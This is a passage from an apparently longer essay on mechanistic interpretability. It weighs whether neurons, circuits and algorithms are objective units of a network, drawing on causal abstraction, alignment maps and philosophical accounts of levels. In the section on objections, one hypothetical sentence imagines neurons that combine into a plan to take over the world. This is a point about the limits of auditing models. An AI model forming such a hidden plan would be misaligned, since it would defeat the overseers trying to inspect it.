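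| Family | Smallest and largest model | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million and 27 billion weights | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion and 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 billion and 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 billion and 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

As Gemma 3 models grow, the share of neurons they need falls from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent, but the number they need rises. Following the largest model through one token would mean tracking 286,000 neurons, and a different set for the next token. Neurons could be real units even if a description in terms of them is too long for anyone to use.

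Neurons in mixture-of-experts models may also look selective partly because the router has already sorted the tokens. In two such models, inneratom-ai found this effect, and sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. Nobody has yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, whose router depends much less on which token it receives.

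### What a neuron adds

Most descriptions of neurons say what makes them fire. In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked instead at what neurons contribute. Whenever a neuron fires, it adds one fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation. To read this vector, they used the Jacobian lens, which *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) explains. The lens estimates how a small change in the stream at one layer affects the final stream, averaged over many prompts and positions, and converts the result into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. If $w$ is the neuron's vector, the scores are

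$$W_U\,\bar J\,w,$$

where $\bar J$ is the average effect and $W_U$ is the matrix that the model uses to turn its final stream into token scores.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that a neuron's vector keeps roughly the same meaning when moved to most other layers. This is surprising for a space with no privileged axes, and it suggests that the layers share a common code, though this code need not line up with individual coordinates of the residual stream.

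Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. The neuron may therefore be a reasonable unit for concepts but too small for facts.

Shone and Dunlap's (2026) companion article, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, reports that neurons detect harmful text better than keyword searches do, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons also steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods do, though steering is as weak a test of neurons as it is of sparse autoencoder features.

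### Counting concepts

Every percentage given for single-meaning neurons depends on how meanings are counted. Cammarata says his figure varies with what one views as "one thing" and how far one looks into weak activations. Tigges and colleagues also accept that whether a neuron is labeled single-meaning can depend on what counts as a single concept.

The best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. *Zoom In* presented it as a mixture of unrelated concepts. When Cammarata looked at the pictures again and asked what one thing they might have in common, he saw a V shape. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* adds that V-shaped flames excite the neuron, and Hindustan Times mentions pool tables and snail shells. The two descriptions make different predictions about such pictures:

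| Picture | "Cat or car" | "V shape" | The neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat's face | Fires | Fires | Fires |
| Front of a car | Fires | Fires | Fires |
| V-shaped flames | Silent | Fires | Fires |
| Pool table | Silent | Fires at the corner | Fires |
| Snail's shell | Silent | Silent | Silent |

"V shape" is therefore more than a new name for the same mixture, because it fits the rows that "cat or car" does not. However, the list "cats, cars, flames and pool tables" also fits every row. To prefer "V shape" to this list, we need to either value short descriptions or test both on new pictures. How well each description fits new pictures is a matter of fact, but how short it is depends on the words we already have.

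Looking at later neurons doesn't settle the count either. Suppose the neuron's activation is $v$, a cat detector computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(v + \text{fur} - 1)$, and a car detector computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(v + \text{metal} - 1)$. A furry animal with a pointed face gives $v = 1$, fur = 1 and metal = 0, so only the cat detector fires. We can say that the neuron detects a V shape, which the cat detector combines with fur, or that the neuron signals "cat or car" and fur resolves the ambiguity. The arithmetic is the same either way. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, Cammarata revised his essay on 30 October to say that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature.

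Other apparent mixtures are easier to resolve. thezvi quotes Cammarata's account of a neuron in a language model that fired mostly on "pr" but also on web addresses in base64. Once decoded, the addresses contained "pr" words, so the neuron was responding to a pattern that the analyst had missed. Cammarata concludes that polysemanticity, the field's word for a neuron having several unrelated meanings, "is often more a claim about the observer than the neuron". But if a neuron counts as a mixture only until someone thinks of a unifying concept, the claim that it has a single meaning must also depend on which concepts people are willing to accept.

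Some neurons change during training in ways that test this willingness. One that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata calls this recursive generalisation. Each step is reasonable, and the training history explains why the same neuron detects these strings, but someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would probably count two concepts.

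Tigges and colleagues try to reduce the dependence on human concepts by sorting a neuron's firings into groups, called modes, according to which earlier neurons cause them and which later neurons they affect. Most neurons have a single mode, or one that matters far more than the rest, but some are polysemantic. This criterion is better than whether the texts that activate the neuron look similar to a reader, because it relies on the network's own connections. But any such sorting still needs a rule for how different two groups of firings must be to count as separate modes.

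The number of uses we count for a neuron can also change when we look at its output instead of its inputs. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds "John" both when the model recalls the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it recalls who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron has two unrelated uses if we count by what activates it, but one if we count by what it adds. The lens makes a count of one more likely because it compares the neuron's vector with tokens, and "John" is a single token. With a lens that had a separate direction for each person called John, we might have counted more than one use.

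### Objections about combinations and rare inputs

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called Cammarata's work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". IBTimes UK reports that he thinks Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and that several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him. This disagreement is the counting problem again, and we cannot tell from the pictures alone whose standard is right.

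His other objection would apply even if every neuron had one meaning. Hindustan Times reports his worry that nobody could guarantee a complete picture, because neurons act in combination. A neuron for pointed objects might form part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks, and correct labels for both neurons would not identify that combination. The parity of a ring of cells is a simple case of the same problem, because it cannot be determined from any single cell.

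The choice of text also limits the evidence. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) notes that researchers took up mechanistic interpretability partly to anticipate what models do in situations unlike their training. A neuron with one mode in ordinary text might have another in such situations, and a rare mode is easy to miss. Tigges and colleagues themselves found a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes.

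### Where superposition might remain

Finding that every neuron has a single meaning would not rule out superposition. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes superposition from polysemanticity, which is a neuron's lack of a short description. If two neurons represent two features along the directions (0.9, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.9), both neurons are polysemantic, but there is no superposition because there are as many dimensions as features. Conversely, every MLP neuron could have a single meaning while the residual stream represented far more features than it has dimensions.

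In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) thinks that typical transformers are close to the second arrangement. The residual stream needs compression much more than the MLP neurons do. If each MLP has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and the model has 30 layers, the stream receives 120 neuron vectors per dimension, so they cannot all be perpendicular. Superposition also causes interference, such as a reading of −0.5 for an absent feature. Linsefors argues that superposition everywhere would produce too much noise, and that correcting the errors would probably use more resources than superposition saved.

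If this is right, neurons would be natural units inside the MLPs, where the nonlinearity fixes the axes, but finding the units of the residual stream would require another method, perhaps sparse autoencoders. Linsefors limits the argument to well-trained models near full capacity and presents it as a reasoned belief, not a measured result.

### Taking the weights apart

Parameter decomposition looks for units in the weights instead of the activations. It writes a weight matrix as a sum of simple components,

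$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top,$$

where component $c$ reads the direction $v_c$ and writes the direction $u_c$. The aim is to find components of which the network needs only a few on any one input, so that removing the rest barely changes its output. If someone rotates the residual stream, the components rotate with it, so the method does not need a privileged basis and can also be applied to attention.

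Components need not match neurons. If two neurons both compute the sum of the same two inputs, their weights form a matrix of four 1s, which is a single component with $u = v = (1, 1)$. A single neuron might also contain more than one component. Suppose a neuron has a weight of 1 from a cat's-ear input and 1 from a car-bonnet input. Its weights (1, 1) could be one component or the sum of two, (1, 0) and (0, 1). If no picture contains both a cat and a car, the network needs only one component per picture either way. A preference for fewer components in total would favour treating the neuron's weights as one component, but the analyst has to add that preference.

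Linsefors cites a result from one such method, VPD, as evidence against superposition in MLPs. VPD finds fewer active components than neurons in the MLPs, but there should be more if the network had packed many mechanisms into each neuron. The result also makes it harder to regard the neuron as the basic unit. Either some neurons do nothing that the method can detect, or several neurons work together as one component, in which case the nonlinearity picks out parts smaller than the mechanism they belong to.

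## Whether circuits and algorithms are fixed by the network

Researchers who agree about a network's units can still disagree about what those units compute together. A full explanation of a behaviour needs an algorithm and a place in the network where that algorithm runs. Researchers usually test a proposed algorithm by causal abstraction, which adds interventions to closure. Very different algorithms can pass this test on the same network, even though every weight is fixed.

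### Swapping intermediate values

Consider a network with three inputs, $a$, $b$ and $c$, which are each 0 or 1, and two hidden neurons:

$$h_1 = a \text{ AND } b, \qquad h_2 = c, \qquad \text{output} = h_1 \text{ AND } h_2.$$

A network of ReLU neurons can output 1 when three binary inputs $a$, $b$ and $c$ are all 1, and 0 otherwise. Its first hidden neuron is $\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$. One algorithm for the same function computes $v = a$ AND $b$ and then $v$ AND $c$. Another computes $w = b$ AND $c$ and then $a$ AND $w$. Both match the network on all eight possible inputs, so nobody could tell from the outputs alone which one the network uses.

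An interchange intervention can tell them apart. The researcher decides which neurons stand for the algorithm's intermediate variable. The researcher then runs the network and the algorithm on one input (the source) and records those neurons' activations and the variable's value. Next, the researcher runs both on another input (the base), but replaces the activations and the variable's value with the recorded ones. If the network carries out the algorithm, the two outputs should match. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of base and source pairs for which the outputs match.

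Suppose $h_1$ stands for $v$. After a swap, the first algorithm takes the value of $a$ AND $b$ from the source and $c$ from the base. The network does the same, so this algorithm passes all 64 swaps.

The second algorithm fails. Let $h_2$ stand for $w$, and take the base (1, 0, 1) and the source (0, 1, 1). In the source, $b$ AND $c$ is 1, and in the base, $a$ is 1, so the algorithm returns 1. The network keeps $h_1 = 0$ from the base and takes $h_2 = 1$ from the source, so it returns 0. Choosing other neurons does not help:

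| Algorithm | Neurons that stand for its variable | Swaps that agree |
|---|---|---|
| ($a$ AND $b$) AND $c$ | $h_1$ | 64 of 64 |
| $a$ AND ($b$ AND $c$) | $h_2$ | 56 of 64 |
| $a$ AND ($b$ AND $c$) | $h_1$ | 52 of 64 |
| $a$ AND ($b$ AND $c$) | $h_1$ and $h_2$ together | 56 of 64 |

The failing scores look high only because most outputs are 0. A program that always returned 0 would also agree with the network on 56 of the 64 swaps of $h_2$.

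Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give the general definition. One map, $\tau$, translates the network's states into the algorithm's states, and another, $\omega$, translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if

$$\tau(\text{network's state after } i) = \text{algorithm's state after } \omega(i)$$

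for every intervention $i$ that $\omega$ translates. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this agreement does not settle where in the network each variable is. A stricter version, constructive abstraction, settles it by giving each variable its own group of neurons, with no neuron in two groups.

Trained networks rarely meet the stricter version, because they tend to spread each variable over many neurons. Researchers therefore apply a reversible function $\varphi$, called an alignment map, to a layer's activations. They swap some entries of the transformed list and then reverse the transformation:

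$$h_{\text{new}} = \varphi^{-1}\big(\varphi(h_{\text{base}}) \text{ with the chosen entries taken from } \varphi(h_{\text{source}})\big).$$

Geiger and colleagues describe a network that had learned to report whether two pairs of objects both match or both differ. The obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches and then compares the results. No groups of neurons corresponded to the two checks, but rotating the layer's activation space was enough to reveal them. How much this tells us about the network depends on what we could have found with other choices of $\varphi$.

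### Rocks that compute

Philosophers faced a similar problem long before anyone applied interchange interventions to networks. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 attacked the idea that an object computes whenever its physical states correspond to the states of a computation. If that were enough, nearly any object would compute nearly anything. For example, a rock warming in the sun passes through a series of states, and so does a computation of 1 AND 1, which reads the first input, reads the second, and outputs 1. If we match the rock's states to the computation's states in order, then by this standard the rock has computed 1 AND 1.

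The pairing succeeds because it only has to fit what actually happened, not what the rock would have done if the second input had been 0. The philosopher David Chalmers therefore required the object to have a separate part for each part of the computation, with matching causal relations among them. Interchange interventions apply much the same requirement to networks. In the example, they rule out $a$ AND ($b$ AND $c$) even though it gives the right output for every input.

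### When the map does the computing

The worry returns if $\varphi$ can be any reversible function. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that every algorithm for a task then fits every network that performs the task, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
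- At every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for each of the algorithm's variables, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
- The network performs the task correctly.

The theorem covers swaps that use values real inputs can produce, which are the ones researchers use in practice.

The example network breaks the second assumption because the inputs (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), the base and source on which the second algorithm failed, both give the hidden state (0, 1). Any $\varphi$ transforms this hidden state the same way for both inputs, so swapping entries between the two results changes nothing, and the network still returns 0 where the algorithm returns 1. No alignment map, however complicated, can make the second algorithm fit this network.

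Suppose we add a third hidden neuron with activation $0.001a + 0.002b$ and no outgoing connections. It cannot affect the output, but all eight inputs now have different hidden states, so the theorem applies. The proof labels each input by reading it as a binary number, so (1, 0, 1) is 5 and (0, 1, 1) is 3. The map $\varphi$ then turns the hidden state of input 5 into (5, 5, 5) and that of input 3 into (3, 3, 3). Every entry now identifies the whole input, so we can look up the value of any variable in any algorithm from any entry.

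Let the second entry stand for $w$. Swapping it gives (5, 3, 5), which no input produces, so we can choose where $\varphi^{-1}$ sends it. The second algorithm outputs 1 for this swap, so we send (5, 3, 5) to an unused hidden state that also produces 1, such as $h_1 = 1$, $h_2 = 1$ and 0.7 for the third neuron. Doing the same for every other mixed combination gives a perfect score. The construction still works with infinitely many inputs. There are more real numbers than texts or images, so the labels and unused states never run out.

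A neuron whose output the rest of the network doesn't use has changed which algorithms fit the network. The correct answers come from $\varphi$, which we filled in using the algorithm. This is a good reason to reject that $\varphi$, but the definition of causal abstraction allows it.

The original network was protected because it discarded information. Its first hidden neuron merges three of the four settings of $a$ and $b$, so the network itself performs a coarse-graining. Language models have less of this protection. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random initial weights almost surely keeps all inputs distinct, if we ignore rounding. Training might make some distinctions very small, but a complicated enough map can amplify them.

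The theorem proves only that suitable maps exist. To see whether training could find them, Sutter and colleagues used reversible neural networks as alignment maps. They first trained a small network on the task of comparing two pairs. With linear maps, the accuracy of the obvious algorithm fell substantially at the third layer, which seemed to show where the network held the results of the two checks. With the flexible maps, accuracy was nearly perfect at every layer, so it no longer indicated where the results were held. The most flexible maps scored over 80 per cent at the first layer even before the network was trained.

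They then tested language models on stories in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the model must supply "Juana". The proposed algorithm stores the order of the names and uses it to choose the answer. Only the two largest Pythia models they tested had learned the task. Yet flexible maps matched the algorithm perfectly to models of every size with random weights. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only late in the largest model's training, roughly tracking the model's own performance on the task.

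Two results count against this. Accuracy was low when the test sentences used names that were not in the map's training data. And for one pair-task algorithm, which begins by copying the first object, accuracy stayed at about 50 per cent with every kind of map. Geiger and colleagues conclude from the experiments that the required maps are strikingly difficult to find, but this fits only the results for that algorithm. Sutter and colleagues attribute the failure to a map that was too small.

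### Counting the explanations of small networks

Several algorithms can fit a network even without a complicated map. Suppose a hidden layer copies $a$, $b$ and $c$, and the output neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b + c - 2)$. If the first two hidden neurons together stand for $v$, swapping in their activations from another input changes the output exactly as it would in ($a$ AND $b$) AND $c$. The same holds for $a$ AND ($b$ AND $c$) if the last two stand for $w$. Both algorithms pass all 64 swaps with no transformation of the activations.

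Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for ambiguities of this kind in trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 subnetworks that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then assigned a logic gate to each neuron in these circuits, keeping only the assignments consistent with the neurons' activations. This gave an average of 535.8 such interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

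One neuron can have several interpretations. For example, an activation of $a + b$ can be 0, 1 or 2. The neuron is an OR gate if we count everything above 0 as "true", and an AND gate if we count only 2 as "true". Both readings can be consistent when the other neurons carry enough information to determine the output.

The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and searching for places in the network where each might run. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, and the search found 159 ways of matching them to neurons.

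As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. No network had only one circuit interpretation. A larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

Some of these explanations do not conflict. If two subnetworks can each compute XOR, the network may simply contain both, and that redundancy is a fact about the network. It is harder to accept that the same neuron is both an OR gate and an AND gate in the same circuit. XOR is also a weak test because it has only four cases, and networks that had to compute several gates at once had fewer explanations. But the number stopped falling significantly after four gates. Choosing the sparsest circuit did not single out one explanation either,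 and Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models has to show why.

### Circuits that change with the examples

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, so researchers estimate which connections matter. They replace the signal on a connection with the signal from a contrasting prompt and measure how much the output changes, or approximate this change with a faster calculation. They average these changes over many prompts and keep the connections with the highest scores as the circuit. The circuit they find therefore depends on the prompts and on the settings of the method.

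Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much circuits vary with the data and settings used to find them. They defined the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either. Averaged over three models and several tasks, the overlap was 0.56 for circuits from random resamples of the same data and 0.80 for circuits from paraphrased prompts. Changing the settings could reduce the overlap further. For a Llama model that had to produce a year later than a given one, one combination of settings gave a circuit with an overlap of only 0.09 with the typical circuit, although the two had almost the same error rate.

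This instability does not prove that several circuits are equally correct, because more data or better estimates might reduce it. Non-identifiability would remain even with unlimited data.

At least some of the variation seems to come from the models themselves. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, developed a scoring method that made circuits more stable under resampling, but rewording the prompts still changed them. They gave GPT-2 Small 1,000 prompts that tested whether it chose a singular or plural verb, using several sentence templates, and found a circuit for each prompt. The templates fell into two groups, with substantial overlap between circuits within each group but almost none across groups. The overlap across groups was much lower than the 0.80 the earlier study found for paraphrases, perhaps because that study did not paraphrase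 prompts for this task and averaged over a whole dataset before extracting each circuit.

If Wu and colleagues are right, GPT-2 Small uses at least two mechanisms for subject–verb agreement, which grammarians treat as one task. The researchers suggest defining a task as the set of prompts that use the same circuit, so that the model determines the task's boundaries. Someone would still have to decide how much two circuits must overlap to count as the same. Wu and colleagues also examined models whose training had forced most weights to zero, hoping this would merge the circuits for different templates. Overlap between templates rose, but so did overlap between different tasks, so the models may have been reusing the same neurons for separate mechanisms.

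Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, make stability a condition for including a component. Their method deletes examples at random, runs an existing circuit-finding algorithm on the rest, and repeats this 1,000 times. It keeps the components that the algorithm selects consistently and leaves out any whose selection varies. If $p$ is the chance of deleting each example and $t$ is the required consistency, then with 99.9 per cent confidence no decision to keep or exclude a component would change if someone added, removed or replaced up to

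$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - t)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

examples. The main settings for images, $p = 0.6$ and $t = 0.95$, give 1.17 before rounding down, so the guarantee covers a change to one example. Larger datasets supported guarantees for up to 59.

The circuits became smaller and often easier to interpret. For digital watches, the method kept neurons that respond to watch faces and dropped many that respond to hands and wrists. In GPT-2 Small, it removed 58 per cent of the connections in a circuit for the task with names, without reducing accuracy.

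However, the guarantee holds for a fixed circuit-finding algorithm, and another algorithm might give a different circuit that is equally stable. The accuracy scores for images also overstate how well the circuits classify, because Anani and colleagues test each class's circuit only on pictures of that class. A circuit that always answered "crocodile" would score 100 per cent on crocodiles. On one set of difficult photographs, the full model was right 7 per cent of the time and the certified circuits 94 per cent, so the circuits do not describe how the full model handles those photographs.

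### What makes an explanation good

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem about unrestricted maps and conclude that "this network implements this algorithm" is a weak claim. Their example is a system that compares two pairs of objects. It checks whether the first pair matches and computes the final answer directly from all four objects, but never checks the second pair separately. A researcher can still reconstruct the second check, because the second pair matches exactly when the first check and the final answer agree. Under that translation, the system implements the algorithm that checks both pairs. But to change the first check while holding the second fixed, a researcher has to rewire part of the system, not just overwrite a number. Geiger and colleagues count this as implementation but doubt that it would be a good explanation.

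Geiger and colleagues think a good explanation should predict behaviour beyond the cases already observed. Suppose a child can compare pairs of shapes with pairs of faces. If the child has learned a general algorithm for comparing pairs, they should also succeed with arrows, provided they can tell up from down. A map that works as a lookup table can't be used to predict how the child will do with arrows because it has no entry for them. The low accuracy of the flexible maps on new names fits this account. They also cite experiments in which variables located by linear maps helped predict how well models would do on unusual versions of a task, such as deciding whether a price in Turkish lira falls between two numbers.

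On this view, explanations should suit the goals and limitations of the people who use them, so the choice of explanation depends partly on the observer, but whether its predictions come true does not.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) propose principles for inferring mechanisms from experiments. They advise researchers to treat the choice of neurons, features or circuits as a hypothesis, and to distinguish showing that a component matters from showing what it does. In their example, briefly silencing one brain region in a zebra finch immediately disrupts its song, but after permanent damage to the region the song recovers. The brief silencing had also disturbed other regions, so its effect did not reveal what the silenced region does. Removing an attention head from a neural network poses a similar problem, because later components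 can partly compensate.

The last principle Hu and colleagues propose is to look for whatever stays the same across conditions. They cite studies in which the algorithm remained fairly constant across training and model sizes while the components that carried it out changed. This would make the algorithm a better candidate for an objective level than the circuit. But the strength of this evidence depends on how the alignment maps are restricted, because with unrestricted maps, researchers could find the same algorithm in every network that performs the task.

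### Whether linearity is a fact or a convention

Most researchers limit alignment maps to linear ones, and the architecture provides a reason to do so. Later layers multiply the residual stream by weights, so a linear map extracts roughly what a later layer could extract in one step. But a network has many layers and could decode in several steps something that no linear map can extract. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks that store a sequence of symbols by giving each symbol a direction and encoding its position as a magnitude, which linear maps cannot separate. They knew of no one who had found a nonlinearly encoded causal variable in a pretrained language model.

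The Pythia experiments offer some support for linearity, because the linear maps improved as the model learned the task, while the most flexible maps fitted it from the start. Sutter and colleagues found this suggestive but could not give a formal reason for preferring linear maps. The linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so they may have been doing some of the task themselves. Researchers had a similar dispute about probes, which can learn a task instead of detecting what a network has learned about it, and they never agreed on how to weigh a probe's accuracy against its complexity.

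Linear maps can also suggest causal pathways that do not exist. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that they can link causally unrelated features to imitate a proposed variable. In one test, a map made the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Restricting the maps to rotations reduces this risk but misses variables with more complicated encodings. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) recommends assigning each variable a separate part of the system, checking that the abstraction does not omit real causal influences, and intervening on several variables at once. These precautions make contrived maps less likely but cannot rule them out.

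Linearity is a convention when researchers assume it for all networks, since the definition of causal abstraction does not require it and some networks violate it. But researchers can test whether a particular network encodes a particular variable linearly. They can train a linear map on some names and check whether it works on new ones. If it does, and the same procedure fails when the network's weights are random, that is good evidence that the network encodes the variable linearly.

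Such evidence may still be consistent with more than one algorithm. Two algorithms fitted the network that copied its inputs, and restricting the allowed maps could not have excluded either, because neither needed a map. That network combines $a$, $b$ and $c$ in a single step, so there is no fact about which two it combines first.

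## What philosophers require of a level of organisation

A description can pass every test of causal abstraction and still not pick out a level, as happened with the network that copied its inputs. Philosophers of science have proposed several further requirements, mostly starting from biology. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Levels of Organization in Biology* (2018), a typical list of biological levels runs from atoms through molecules, cells and organisms to the biosphere, and things on each level consist of things on the level below.

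InceptionV1 has a dog-head unit fed by two mirrored pathways. Philosophers' requirements for a level differ enough that they would disagree about whether "dog head" belongs to a higher level than these pathways and their neurons, and about what evidence would settle the question.

### Layers of parts and wholes

Oppenheim and Putnam gave the classic account of levels in *Unity of Science as a Working Hypothesis* (1958). They divided nature into six levels: elementary particles, atoms, molecules, cells, multicellular living things and social groups. Everything above the lowest level had to break down into things on the next level down, and nothing could have a part on a higher level than its own.

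They meant these levels as steps towards a single science. A theory of cells "micro-reduces" a theory of organisms if it deals with the parts of organisms and explains every observation that the theory of organisms explains. Such reductions accumulate, so psychology might reduce to the behaviour of nerve cells, nerve cells to biochemistry, and biochemistry to atomic physics, even though nobody could ever derive a person's behaviour directly from particles.

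The dog-head circuit reduces in this way, since its weights and activations explain everything the unit does. But features do not form a level above neurons. The dog-head unit is a single neuron, so it has no neurons as parts, while a feature in superposition is spread over many neurons. Placing features one level above neurons would therefore break the rule about decomposition.

Oppenheim and Putnam also saw that a reduction can be trivial. Suppose we call an atom "Tran" if it belongs to a transparent substance. We can then "explain" why water is transparent by saying that all its atoms are Tran. To rule this out, they fixed in advance the terms that a theory at each level may use. For particles, these covered position, time, mass-energy and charge. The unrestricted alignment maps that Sutter and colleagues studied have the same fault as "Tran", because the maps themselves can supply the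 algorithm's answers. The usual remedy, allowing only linear maps, similarly limits in advance what may count as an explanation.

### Peaks of predictability

The philosopher William Wimsatt replaced the single stack of levels with a branching tree. Craver explains in *Levels* that the tree has branches because different kinds of whole have different kinds of parts. Galaxies and societies, for example, are both large but belong on different branches.

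Wimsatt also proposed that levels are peaks of regularity and predictability. On a graph of how regularly things behave at each size, levels would appear as sharp peaks, and a flat graph would mean that the world has no levels. Wimsatt conjectured that the graph has a high, narrow peak at single atoms and lower, broader ones at larger sizes. Craver objects that nobody has tested this, and that causes readily act across sizes. A five-millimetre louse can attach itself to a thirteen-metre whale, and gravity acts on planets as well as on the tiny balance organs of the inner ear.

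The idea should be easier to test in a neural network, because researchers can measure every variable on as many inputs as they like. They would need another measure of scale to replace size, such as the number of variables in the description. They would also have to judge how regularly the variables at each scale behave relative to how many there are, since no coarser description can predict the output better than the complete microstate does.

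Existing measurements give mixed results. Lin found sharp drops in the eigenvalues of a network that does modular addition, which is roughly what a peak would look like. When Leask and colleagues enlarged sparse autoencoder dictionaries, the error fell steadily and no size stood out. *Zoom In* offers evidence that the dog-head unit responds to the right pictures, but this does not show whether a coarser variable, such as "animal", or a finer one, such as "head facing left", would behave more regularly.

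### Levels inside a mechanism

Craver prefers a notion of level that applies only within a given mechanism. Every mechanism is for doing something, and what it does determines which things count as its parts. Suppose Eric's team wins a pool tournament. Eric's hair is part of Eric, but it didn't contribute to the win, so it isn't part of the mechanism. The contraction of his arm muscles contributed to his shot, and the shot contributed to the victory, so these three events are on three levels. If neither of two things is part of the other, the question of which is at a higher level usually has no answer.

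On this account, the dog-head circuit has levels. If we want to explain how the network detects dog heads at any angle, the two pathways are one level below the whole circuit, and the earlier detectors that feed each pathway are another level down. A car detector elsewhere in the network is not part of this hierarchy. The relevant evidence is causal, such as whether silencing the left-facing pathway stops the unit from responding to heads that face left but leaves most of its other responses intact, as it should.

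Someone still has to choose what to explain. A researcher who asks how the network distinguishes a husky from a malamute may divide the same layers differently. Craver gives a similar example from biology, in which the anatomist Camillo Golgi divided cells by their visible structure, while the physiologist Alan Hodgkin divided them into membranes, voltages and currents. But measurements can show that a choice was poor because it lumped two phenomena together. Wu and colleagues' evidence of two mechanisms for subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 Small suggests that "agreement" may not be a single phenomenon there.

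### Marr's three descriptions

David Marr's levels (computation, algorithm and hardware) are three descriptions of one system, not of a whole and its parts, so Craver treats them as levels of realisation. The hardware realises the algorithm without causing it, just as the movements of the heart's chambers make up the heartbeat without causing it.

An algorithm can also carry out different computations in different settings. A device that subtracts 3 from 5 normally computes a difference. If its inputs and output are base-2 logarithms, the same operation divides 32 by 8 and gives 4.

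Kelly, in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, argues that the algorithmic level is the one we understand poorly in language models. We know that the models predict the next token and that their hardware multiplies matrices, but we can't infer from either fact which representations they use. "Dog head" is such a representation, so it belongs to the algorithmic level of InceptionV1, and the neurons and weights implement it. Predicting tokens is a task for the whole model, but what a single component computes may depend on its surroundings, as with the device that subtracts.

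This classification is easy to obtain, because Marr's levels correspond to questions that can be asked about any information-processing system, but answering those questions takes evidence. If interchange interventions support one algorithm and exclude its rivals, "dog head" may be the right answer to the question about representation. If several algorithms pass these tests, the algorithmic level still exists in Marr's sense, but we don't know which of them belongs there.

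### Levels of description and levels of reality

List (2019), in *Levels*, offers a definition broad enough to cover several of these uses. A system of levels consists of the levels together with mappings from lower ones to higher ones. In the version meant to describe reality, each level has its own set of possible worlds, and each world settles every fact at that level. A mapping

$$\sigma: \Omega \to \Omega'$$

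takes each lower-level world to the higher-level world that it determines. Every higher-level world must have at least one lower-level world that realises it, and most have many. In the two-neuron layer, the mapping is $\sigma(a, b) = a + b$.

These levels need not form a single ranking. Biology and geology may both be higher than physics without either being higher than the other. The same is true of two coarse-grainings of the two-neuron layer, one by the sum of the neurons' activations and the other by which neuron is more active.

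List distinguishes this ontological notion from levels of description, which are languages for talking about the world, and levels of explanation, which use those languages to explain things. He shows that any consistent language determines a set of worlds, each of which settles every sentence in the language. That result establishes little by itself, since even a language about the seventh decimal place of one activation would determine such a set.

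In *Levels of Description and Levels of Reality*, List (2022) adds an argument from the success of science. If scientists need several levels of description to give their best explanations, it would be something of a miracle if nothing in reality corresponded to them. The philosopher John Heil objects that this means inferring features of the world from our ways of describing it.

"Dog head" clearly belongs to a level of description. It also belongs to an explanatory level if it helps us understand why the network responds as it does, and the mirrored pathways suggest that it does. The argument from success is harder to apply, because the weights are already enough to predict every output. Coarse descriptions of networks, such as the written descriptions of neurons that Tigges and colleagues tested, have also had only partial success so far. It would be surprising if such descriptions corresponded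 to nothing, but their partial success does not show that science cannot do without them.

### Scale and composition instead of levels

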